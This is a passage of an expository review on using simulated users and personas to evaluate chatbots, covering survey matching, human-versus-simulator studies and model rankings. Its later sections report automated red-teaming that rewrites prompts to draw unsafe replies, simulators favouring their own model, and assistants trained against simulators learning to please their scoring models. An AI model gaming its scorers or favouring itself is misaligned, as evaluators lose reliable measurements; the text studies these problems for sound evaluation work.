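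A simulator first answers a personality questionnaire as each persona. The questionnaire measures the Big Five traits, such as extraversion, and the researchers had answers to it from a million real people. They estimate how common each persona's pattern of answers is among real people, then divide that by how common it is among the personas. A pattern shared by 2% of people but 1% of personas gets a ratio of 2. They keep the 70% of personas with the highest ratios. They then use optimal transport to pair the remaining personas' answers with human ones using the least total adjustment, and draw a final set of 5,000, favouring personas whose answers need little adjustment.

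The table shows the average of four measures of distance from human answers. The selection did not use the other questionnaires, one of which measures grit.

| Persona set | Big Five | Three other questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas | 0.417 | 0.441 |
| Best earlier persona set | 0.383 | 0.337 |
| Real posts, no selection | 0.264 | 0.239 |
| Real posts, with selection | 0.186 | 0.226 |

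Selection reduced the error by 29% on the questionnaire it was fitted to but by only 5% on the other three. On those three, almost nine tenths of the improvement over the best earlier set came from the source material. Here too, the comparison included only other persona sets and a simulator with no persona, whose best score on the Big Five was 0.918. It did not include a demographics-only prompt.

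The gain from selection may transfer poorly because it depends on simulated answers, not on the real personalities of the people described. Suppose a simulator makes nearly everyone too agreeable. Selection will then favour descriptions of unusually disagreeable people, because only they produce enough disagreeable answers. The selected set matches the human scores only because it contains too many disagreeable people, which offsets the simulator's bias. The two errors may not cancel on another task. Like raking, selection also can't supply answers that none of the personas gives.

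### Traits from published research

A long persona can still omit what determines the answer. For a test of who believes false headlines, a habit of careful reasoning probably matters more than a favourite meal. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses traits for each task from a database of 11,638 social science studies. GPT-5.2 extracted the variables each study measured, and how they were related, from its title and abstract. For a new task, the program retrieves 20 relevant studies, merges their findings into a diagram that leads from demographics through traits to the outcome, and keeps the best-connected traits (three in the experiments). It then uses a copula to draw trait values for each persona, conditional on the persona's demographics.

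The researchers tested this on three surveys with individual human answers. In one, 1,000 people had judged which of 20 headlines were real. Each persona had the demographics of one of these people, and with every simulator, the personas scored higher on average than the people did. The table shows the difference in number of headlines.

| Simulator | Demographics alone | Plus a life story | Plus traits guessed by a model | Plus traits from studies |
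|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 0.9 |

Guessed traits did not help, and life stories helped only one simulator. Traits from the literature removed between half and four fifths of the excess. They improved individual accuracy less. GPT-5.2's average error per person fell from 5.1 headlines to 4.3.

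The second survey covered software developers' attitudes to AI tools. Agreement between each persona and its matched developer rose from 0.05–0.09 with demographics alone to 0.31–0.40, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large misses more heavily. On the third survey, about whether governments should reduce income differences, DeepSeek's average error on the five-point scale fell from 1.15 to 0.97, while GPT-5.2's rose from 0.81 to 0.83.

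GPT-5.2 also exaggerated how much education affects views on income differences. The real correlation was 0.04. The simulated correlation was 0.11 with demographics alone, 0.12 with the added traits and 0.15 with life stories, so extra detail made the exaggeration slightly worse.

Abstracts rarely report how a trait is distributed, and most give the direction of an effect without its size, so GPT-5.2 supplied the distributions and many of the effect sizes. The published studies mainly determined which traits to include and whether each raises or lowers the outcome, which seems to have been enough to help on two of the three tasks.

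### Matching the behaviour in a set of conversations

Questionnaires reveal little about how a simulated user will behave with a chatbot. *Beyond Individual Personas* (Liu, Khaziev and colleagues, 2026) introduces PopAlign-Bench, which measures this behaviour across whole sets of dialogues. The benchmark has four collections, each with 1,000 training and 500 test conversations. Two come from existing datasets of task-based and factual dialogues, and two from Reddit discussions. A language model labels every conversation on 12 behaviours, including brevity, politeness, persistence and the user's reaction to errors. For each behaviour, the benchmark compares the synthetic and reference distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical.

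The GroupPersona method finds 73 to 104 recurring combinations of behaviours in each collection of training conversations. For each new dialogue, it picks one combination with probability proportional to its frequency and gives the simulator a matching profile, including the usual number of turns and message length.

| Method | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Best of seven existing methods | 0.234 |
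| GroupPersona | 0.177 |
| GroupPersona with random groups | 0.245 |
| GroupPersona without length statistics | 0.243 |
| Two samples of reference conversations | 0.026 |

GroupPersona closed about 27% of the gap between the best existing method and the reference samples. It lost this whole advantage when the groups were random or when the profile omitted the length statistics, so much of it depends on telling the simulator how long to talk. The comparison favours GroupPersona because the existing methods had no access to the training conversations. None of those methods was a plain demographic prompt.

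Liu and colleagues ran a check on data not used to form the groups, using two separate schemes to label questions, commands, thanks and so on. The divergence fell from 0.145 to 0.112. But the test conversations came from the same collections as the training ones, so nobody yet knows whether the method would work for a new population. Also, the Reddit users weren't talking to an assistant.

A judge model gave the reference conversations an average quality score of 6.9. GroupPersona scored 7.5, and four of the seven existing methods scored above 8. Choosing the simulator with the highest quality score would have meant choosing one of the less realistic ones.

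### When a model writes more of the persona

In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) built four tiers of personas on the same census records, varying how much of each persona came from a model.

| Tier | What it adds | Source of the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Census only | Age, sex, race and state | Census data |
| Objective details | Income, education, occupation | A model chooses from fixed categories |
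| Subjective details | Politics, leisure tastes | A model writes freely within a template |
| Description | Free-form biography | A model writes freely |

One study used six open models to generate about a million personas and simulate the US presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, the personas based only on census data came closest to the real 2024 result. Each richer tier of personas moved the vote further left, until every state voted Democratic. The 2016 and 2020 simulations also shifted left, even though the training data presumably included those results.

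As the model wrote more, the personas also increasingly preferred an expensive green car to a cheap polluting one, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could show that the preferences shifted but not that they were wrong, as they could with the election results.

The bias may arise because the persona texts became more positive with each tier. The free-form biographies were full of words like "proud", "community" and "heritage", and hardly mentioned hardship. The bias doesn't always run in the same direction, however. In a simulation of the 2020 election, the model Yi-34B leaned heavily to the right.

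In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a 24-item personality questionnaire, without any demographics. For each set, they asked the models to describe a matching person, including age, gender, race, religion and politics.

| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 44.8% | 29.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
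| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 77.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

No model produced a single Muslim or Jewish persona. GPT-4o simulated the questionnaire answers from a profile of students who were 79% female, so there is no real population to compare these figures with. But all five models received identical answers, and the share of women in their personas ranged from 0% to 91%. These models are now old, and newer ones may have different defaults, but they will still have to use some default when the input doesn't determine a persona's demographics.

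A personality check would not have revealed any of this, because when the personas retook the questionnaire, their average scores were mostly close to the originals.

Amidei and colleagues then raised every answer set to the maximum on psychoticism, a scale associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The non-binary share rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no literature that links psychoticism to non-binary identity. An evaluator who generated hostile users this way could mistake how a chatbot treats non-binary people for how it responds to hostility.

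### Real detail and invented detail

The source of a detail matters because it determines how common the detail is within a group. A group can be the right size but have the wrong mix of people. For example, too few of NVIDIA's personas of young Korean men were doing military service. Suppose half of a group rents and half owns, and 70% of renters and 30% of owners support a cap on rents. Real support is 50%. If a model writes 80% of the personas as renters, simulated support is 62%, even if the simulator answers perfectly for both renters and owners. Copying the detail from a random sample of real members would keep the mix about right, which adds information about the group rather than a model's assumptions about it. Neither copied nor invented details correct how the simulator responds to them.

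This explains the leftward drift across the four tiers and the failure of guessed traits on the headline test. It explains much less well the results of Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from real people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys, and compared them with a prompt that gave one demographic label. On the General Social Survey, answers generated with the label had a total variation distance of 0.151 from the real answers. The distance was 0.160 for personas that Claude had invented for each group, 0.163 for those from shopping histories and 0.169 for those from film reviews. The film-review personas did worse than the invented ones on four of five surveys.

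Real detail can fail because it is irrelevant, since someone's taste in films may be a poor predictor of their view of the courts. It can also fail because the persona is assigned to the wrong demographic group. Claude had to guess each reviewer's or shopper's demographics, and often guessed wrong. For personas from other surveys, Lee and colleagues could use the respondents' true demographics instead. This reduced the error in all 12 combinations of source and target survey, and raised the number that beat the single label from one to six. The result agrees with Anthology, in which randomly assigning life stories made results worse.

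Invented detail sometimes helps as well. Anthology's stories did not come from real people, yet with Llama they did slightly better than the labels on all three surveys. Hu and colleagues had a model rewrite personas to suit particular groups. It turned a 25-year-old married man saving for a house into Markus from Munich, who supports welfare policies and puts collective well-being above individualism. The original persona included neither view. The rewritten sets still matched human surveys better, and one distance measure fell from 0.44 to 0.29 for US teenagers and by 2% to 7% for three world regions. Some of the gain must come from just telling the simulator that the person is an American teenager, since the original personas came from all sorts of people, but a model's assumptions about a group can also be roughly right.

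In practice the two kinds of detail are hard to keep apart, because a model usually writes the final text. Synthia's personas are based on real posts but also contain invented details, which are its unsupported claims. MetaPersona's effect sizes are partly a model's guesses about real studies. A scheme with 1,290 attributes, like MatrAIx's, gives a model many opportunities to add such details.

Respondents' own survey answers were the real detail that helped most reliably in Lee and colleagues' tests, and also the hardest to get. Lee and colleagues wrote personas from respondents' true demographics and their answers to part of the General Social Survey, then predicted their answers to the remaining questions. These personas did better than the single label when they drew on at least 40% of the questions. With 80%, the distance in three splits of the questions fell from 0.131 to 0.111, from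 0.147 to 0.139 and from 0.169 to 0.153. The improvement is modest given that it requires answers to four fifths of the survey, and an evaluator with that many human answers could instead use them to correct the simulated results directly.

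## Simulated users compared with real people in the same tasks

Most of the tests so far compared survey answers. Chatbot evaluators also need to know how a simulated user behaves over a whole conversation, and whether the tested model succeeds as often with simulated users as with real ones. The most direct way to find out is to replace the simulator with real people and change nothing else.

### A customer-service test with a replaceable customer

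Tau-bench, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues released in 2024, makes this swap easy. It tests an agent, meaning a language model that can act through software tools, on serving the customers of a shop or an airline. The agent can look up and change database records and must follow company rules on matters such as refunds. A simulator plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. In one script, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size, backlit, clicky keyboard, the customer would rather exchange only the thermostat.

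After the conversation, a program counts the agent as successful if the database is in exactly the state the correct actions would have produced and the agent's messages contained all the required information. The benchmark has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent and the check work the same way whether a simulated user or a real person writes the customer's messages.

A conversation can succeed even when the simulated customer doesn't follow its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scored the customer separately on tasks of this kind and found that it had broken its instructions in nearly a quarter of the successful conversations.

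### One generic simulator and several groups of people

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first tested GPT-4o on all 115 shop tasks, changing only the model that simulated the customer. GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer simulators may have seen the tasks in training, so the highest figure could reflect either the simulator's greater skill or its prior exposure to the tasks.

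The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 per group. The American groups combined three age bands with two dialects. White participants said they mostly spoke Standard American English, and Black participants said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. Participants in the other countries were all aged 18 to 34. Each person did four shop tasks from a pool of 18, with instructions to converse as they normally would.

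To choose the pool, the researchers had run the benchmark five times with GPT-4o on both sides. The number of successes out of five put each task at one of six difficulty levels, from 0% to 100%, and they took three tasks from each level. They then calculated the outcome calibration error, which is the average gap between the tested model's success rates with simulated and with real users over those levels:

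error = Σ w(i) · |m(i) − s(i)|

Here m(i) is the success rate with people at level i, s(i) is the rate with simulated users, and w(i) is the level's share of the human conversations. Because the formula uses absolute differences, an overstatement at one level can't cancel an understatement at another.

| Participants | Success rate | Outcome calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
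| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The dialect gap remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at almost 19 points, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

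The reason the dialect groups differed is less clear. The groups also differed in race, and the researchers classified people by their everyday English rather than by the messages they typed. The agent may not be the main cause either. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62% of the failures to the user alone and 24% to the agent alone. In 45 failed conversations with simulated users, they attributed 40% to the user alone and 49% to the agent alone. Some of the human failures presumably occurred because participants misread a script about a thermostat they didn't own.

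The simulator in this comparison had no demographic identity. Seshadri and colleagues replaced names in the scripts with codes such as "User b63" and removed character descriptions, so they compared every group with the same generic customer. They did not simulate a speaker of African American Vernacular English, so we can't tell from the results whether such a persona would have been a better or worse stand-in.

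The study tested one kind of demographic persona, in an appendix, by giving the simulator a typical first name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 0.5 for Nigerians and 8.6 for Kenyans. The simulated conversations contained no obvious cultural references or stereotyped language, so it is hard to say what the persona changed. The study did not test personas with a specified dialect, race or age.

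### How much of the calibration error is noise

Simulated success averages 50% over the six levels by design, and American participants averaged 45.2%. The simulation therefore overestimated success by 4.8 points overall, but its errors at individual levels were much larger. On the hardest tasks, where simulated users never succeeded, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks where simulated users succeeded 60% of the time, people succeeded 39.0% of the time.

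Some of this error comes from sorting the tasks into levels based on only five runs each. A task that fails all five runs can still have some chance of success. If true success rates with the simulator were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the tasks with no successes would have an average true rate of about 14%, and those with five successes about 86%. Rerunning the same simulator many times would then give a calibration error of nearly 9 points, even with no people involved. This is only a rough guide, because the real spread of success rates is unknown. But the levels do seem unstable, since 11 of the 18 tasks changed level when Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite. They attribute this to the prompt, though repeating the original prompt would probably have moved some tasks too.

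Small samples add to the error. Forty people doing four tasks each produce about 27 conversations per level, so chance alone would contribute around 7 points. With only three tasks per level, one confusing script can also distort the results for that level.

The difference between the dialects is harder to dismiss, because the simulated figures are the same for both groups. If people succeed 39.4% of the time and the simulation predicts 50%, the calibration error is at least about 10.6 points, no matter how well the levels are measured.

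### Thirty-one simulators against 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on all 165 tasks. They recruited 451 people in the United States in three batches, each of which covered every task. Comparing the batches shows how closely one set of people matches another, a baseline the smaller study lacks.

Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four cover behaviour: communication style, the amount of information given, clarification, and reactions to errors. For each behaviour, such as the share of messages with a polite phrase, the score is

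200 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. The fifth part is 100 minus the outcome calibration error in percentage points. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the conversation match people's ratings.

| Part of the index | Another batch of people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
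|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **62.0** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators. Most of its shortfall comes from style and ratings.

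People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o as the simulated user. In one task, a man returning an air purifier typed just his name and postcode when the agent asked for them, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three. GPT-4o also sounded unsure twice as often as people did, and when something went wrong it tended to suggest another approach, whereas people complained or repeated themselves. The measure of reactions to errors is crude because it counts certain words in all of the user's messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

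Given the same questionnaire as the participants, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human higher than they did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. But it was slightly stricter than they were about whether the agent had completed the task.

People also considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check. The check may still be right, since a customer can't see that the agent has charged the wrong card. But because of this disagreement, a simulator could reproduce the benchmark's success rate perfectly and still predict user satisfaction poorly.

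A simulator's general ability predicted its realism poorly. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the far more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. Only OpenAI's models tended to become more realistic as they became more capable.

The index gives style more influence than many evaluators would want. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 on the index, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between batches of people. An evaluator who cares only about success rates would have done better with it than with GPT-5.1, which scored 73.5 but had an error of 17.2 points.

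To make GPT-5-mini act more like the participants, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told it to reveal information gradually, ask questions, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its politeness moved closer to the human level, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

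### Why both studies find that simulation inflates success

The errors in the two studies seem to run in opposite directions. With GPT-5.2 as the tested model, people succeeded 63.6% of the time, while most general-purpose simulators produced higher success rates, up to 77.8%. Seshadri and colleagues report that simulation understates success on the hardest tasks.

The published figures imply that simulation overstated American participants' success at practically every level except the hardest, where it couldn't because the researchers had picked tasks on which simulated users never succeeded. The six levels have roughly equal weight, so a calibration error of 15.1 means that the absolute gaps add up to about 91 points. The hardest level accounts for 31 of these and the 60% level for 21, which leaves 39 for the other four. Simulated success averaged 50% and real success 45.2%, so overstatements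 exceed understatements by about 29 points across the six levels. To produce that difference, simulation must have overstated success at the other four levels by a combined 39 points, which is the whole of their absolute error.

The studies largely agree, but the size of the inflation differs. This is partly because the hardest tasks make up a sixth of the 18-task pool, a larger share than in the full set of shop tasks. GPT-4o succeeded about two thirds of the time on that full set. The studies also differed in the models they tested, their participants and their definitions of difficulty.

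Both studies paid participants to play customers. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compares simulators with real purchases, points out that a simulated user with a fixed goal can't decide against it. The paid participants could hardly do so either. Neither group represents real customers who give up halfway, so the gap between simulated users and real customers may be larger than the two studies found.

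### Models trained to write like users

Prompted simulators may be too cooperative because developers trained the underlying models to be assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to play the user. They had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each of about 384,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. They then trained UserLM-8b, a small Llama model, to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, or to end the conversation where the real user had.

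UserLM-8b was much better than prompted models at stopping when real users stopped. It was also better at staying in role. When an assistant said it didn't know the answer to a quiz question and asked the user for it, UserLM-8b avoided answering 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. Larger assistant models were often worse at playing users than smaller ones. GPT-4o, for example, did worse than GPT-4o mini on four of six measures.

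GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. It may be, but they had no people do the same tasks, so GPT-4o's score with real users could fall between the two scores or outside that range.

On tau-bench, UserLM-8b was less realistic than GPT-4o, as the table above shows. The tested model succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, as it did with the three other simulators built for human-like behaviour. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to a limited ability to follow complicated scripts. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and in the maths and coding tests it added demands of its own in 44% of conversations. Such demands may be realistic, but in tau-bench they can leave the database in the wrong state.

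These models imitate users in general. Naous and colleagues leave models of particular groups to future work, so training on real messages has not yet solved the problem of representing groups such as older users or speakers of a particular dialect.

### When a correct ranking survives a wrong level

Many evaluators want to know which of two models is better and don't need either model's exact success rate. A biased simulator may be good enough for that. If m₁ and m₂ are the models' true scores and e₁ and e₂ are the simulator's errors, the simulated difference is

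s₁ − s₂ = (m₁ − m₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

If a simulator adds 14 points to every model's score, the scores are wrong but the models are still ranked correctly. Two models switch places only if the simulator's errors on them differ by more than their true scores do, and in the opposite direction.

Errors that depend on the user's group may affect the ranking. In this example, group A makes up 60% of users and group B 40%.

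| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, real users | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| Model 2, real users | 70% | 65% | 68% |
| Model 1, simulator that adds 10 points for A and 20 for B | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Model 2, same simulator | 80% | 85% | 82% |
| Model 1, simulator that makes B behave like A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2, same simulator | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The first simulator's error is twice as large for group B, but it is the same for both models, so model 2 still scores 4 points higher. The second simulator removes the difference between the groups, which adds 40 points to model 1's score with group B but only 5 to model 2's, so the worse model comes out 10 points ahead. A group-dependent error reverses the ranking if it also differs enough between the models. This is likely when one model performs well with unusual users and another does not, which is often the difference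 the evaluator wants to detect.

Comparisons between groups are less reliable. The first simulator ranks the models correctly but shrinks model 1's gap between the groups from 40 points to 30. The generic simulator in Seshadri and colleagues' study gave one success rate for everybody, so it would have shown no dialect gap.

### Whether simulators rank models as people do

The two tau-bench studies can't show whether simulated users and people rank models similarly, because in each, people talked to only one tested model. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people got maths tutoring or help with a document from nine models. GPT-4o then played the users, and a separate copy of it rated the results. The researchers averaged each model's ratings separately by difficulty or document type, which gave 27 averages per task. The rank correlation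 between simulated and human averages was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator had a profile of each user's habits and, for documents, their preferences.

GPT-4o had extracted those profiles from the same conversations it then imitated. They recorded details that no attribute table contains, such as typical message length and how the user gave feedback. The result therefore shows how a simulator performs with detailed knowledge of a real user, not with a demographic persona. On the document task, people also rated all but two weak models similarly, and identifying weak models is easier than ranking the rest. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that, on the same conversations, ratings from specially trained simulators correlate better with people's ratings than those from prompted simulators.

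A more realistic test uses people with their own goals. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, studied 351 real sessions in which users made web apps, games, images and other things with an agent. They replayed these sessions with six simulators and nine tested models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reaction in each user message, such as accepting or correcting the work, and the balance of these reactions gave each model a satisfaction score. The reference ranking came from about 1,000 other real sessions per model, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 also labelled.

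Kendall's tau measures agreement between the rankings as the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The best simulator, which used the SimulatorArena method, scored 0.67, ordering 30 of the 36 pairs of the nine models correctly. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 imitated users' overall behaviour best but scored only 0.44, with 26 correct pairs. MIMESIS-9B, a model trained to simulate users, had the lowest ranking score. The four-pair difference between the first two simulators could easily be chance, but realistic behaviour clearly doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

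One example suggests why. A simulated user asked two models for a logo and a banner for a video channel. One model delivered both images and the other supplied only prompts to paste into an image generator, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". If a simulated user approves everything, its ratings can't show which model did better work.

Favouritism distorts rankings more directly. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told the simulator to excuse one model's mistakes, the ranking got worse, but quality measures from three earlier studies did not detect the change. Simulators can also favour a model without being told to. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how models handle emotional situations, two simulators each gave a higher score to its own model. Their rankings correlated with a human ranking at 0.82 and 0.70. Most of the disagreement came from a few models, including the two that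 people ranked highest, which were in the middle of both simulators' rankings.

Personas may not improve rankings, just as they may not improve survey answers. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked 12 search systems by how satisfied simulated users with personas were, and Kendall's tau with an official ranking was 0.66. In a rescored comparison, tau was 0.72 with personas and 0.79 for a judge that only assessed whether the passages were relevant.

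Simulated rankings are least reliable when developers have trained one of the models against the simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulators, including a model prompted to play a user and another fine-tuned on real users' messages. Language models scored the resulting conversations out of 100, and 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks.

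| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with fine-tuned simulator | People's preference over the initial assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained against role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained against fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

In tests with the role-playing simulator, the assistant trained with it appeared to have improved by 20 points, but people saw no difference between it and the initial assistant. These tests also failed to distinguish it from the second trained assistant, which people preferred 57.3% of the time. Tests with the fine-tuned simulator did distinguish the two, but they also showed a 12-point improvement in the first assistant that people didn't notice. The language models that scored the conversations had also supplied the training rewards, so part of both increases probably comes from assistants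 learning to produce responses that those models score highly. Testing each assistant with a simulator it had not trained against revealed much of the problem without any human participants.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing all models with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. To support a claim about groups, the human test would need enough people from each group, and they would have to use more than one of the models. Seshadri and colleagues measured group differences with only one model, while Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine models but pooled their users. Neither design measures how the simulator's error varies across combinations of group and model, and that variation determines whether a ranking holds for a particular group.

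## Personas in safety, sycophancy and mental-health tests

Many evaluators who test safety with simulated users want to find dangerous failures before real users do, rather than rank models or measure failure rates.

### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

Suppose a chatbot tells a simulated pregnant woman who reports bleeding that she can wait a few days, and gives the same advice when the evaluator repeats the conversation. This shows that the chatbot can give dangerous advice, as long as a real person could plausibly write the same messages. To claim that the chatbot gives such advice to 3% of pregnant users, the evaluator also needs simulated women who behave like real ones and are weighted to match the population of pregnant users.

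*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses personas only to search for prompts that draw unsafe replies. It automates red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to expose its faults. A program rewrites test prompts from the viewpoint of a persona, either a professional tester or an ordinary user. It can also generate new personas, and keeps one if a language model rates it at least as suitable for the prompt as the current persona. The method drew unsafe replies more often than the automated method it builds on, and the prompts stayed varied.

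The share of prompts that succeed describes the search rather than the users, because it would rise if the program got better at choosing prompts, even if the tested model and its users stayed the same. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that automated personas only approximate real people's perspectives, so they built a version in which people write the personas. Eleven industry practitioners tried it. Its suggestions led some of the practitioners to ideas they would not have had alone.

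Finding no failures is weaker evidence than finding one. If a failure occurs in one of every 1,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 conversations. Even these odds assume that simulated users trigger the failure as often as real ones. In the earlier example of a chatbot that becomes dangerous when users leave out five or more details, simulated users who always mention nearly everything would never reveal the problem, however many were tested.

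### Oversampling vulnerable users

An evaluator can search for failures among vulnerable users and still estimate the failure rate for all users, if they know each group's real share of the population. Suppose vulnerable users make up half the personas but only 5% of the population, and the chatbot fails with 20% of them and 4% of the others. The raw failure rate is 12%. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 4%, or 4.8%.

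As in the earlier example of users over 65, oversampling makes the estimate of the group's rate more precise. Its standard error is about 1.8 percentage points with 500 personas in each group, compared with 5.7 points in a proportional sample of 1,000, but the standard error of the overall rate rises slightly, from 0.67 to 0.84 points.

The correction works only if the simulated failure rates are accurate. If the chatbot actually fails 40% of vulnerable users, the true total is 5.8%, but reweighting still gives 4.8%. An error in the rate for other users distorts the total far more. If that rate is actually 8% instead of 4%, the true total is 8.6%. An evaluator who works only on making the vulnerable personas realistic may therefore measure that group's failure rate accurately but still get the total badly wrong.

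The 5% is often a guess too, because official statistics seldom count people who are "vulnerable" in the sense a test needs. If the true share were 10%, the total would be 5.6%. The evaluator should also define vulnerability the same way in the weights as in the personas. For example, the share of survey respondents with any history of depression is the wrong weight for personas in an acute crisis.

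### Whether the judge sees the persona

The safety of a reply can depend on facts the user never mentioned. Advice to cut calories may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone who has had anorexia. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such facts change a safety score.

The researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and personal finance, using questions modelled on Reddit posts. People with postgraduate degrees and self-reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that compounded each other, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. The researchers kept the three best profiles for each vulnerability level in each of eight topics, 72 in total.

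Another model, o3, then scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client whose profile it could read. Without a profile, the replies averaged about 5, which the scale labels "safe". With a profile, the same replies scored 5 to 6 for low-vulnerability clients and about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for high-vulnerability clients. For medium-vulnerability clients, the score dropped by about a point on health and hardly changed on finance.

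Real users would mention some of these facts themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five of them to the question. They used either the facts regular users of language models said they would mention or the facts professionals considered most relevant. The two lists overlapped heavily, and the choice between them made no significant difference. With five facts in the question, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge without the profile.

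The judge is the weak part of this evidence. Nobody compared its scores with those of doctors or financial advisers, and a judge that reads about a poor, ill and isolated client might mark down almost any advice. It did give higher scores for some clients of low vulnerability, so it doesn't penalise every reply that comes with a profile. The profiles are also not a representative sample, as the researchers point out, so the two-point drop doesn't measure how many users get unsafe advice. But the drop does show that s(g), a group's simulated score in the earlier formula, can be wrong even with a perfect simulator if the evaluator uses the persona to write the prompt and then hides the persona from the judge.

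### How clinical evaluations chose and checked their personas

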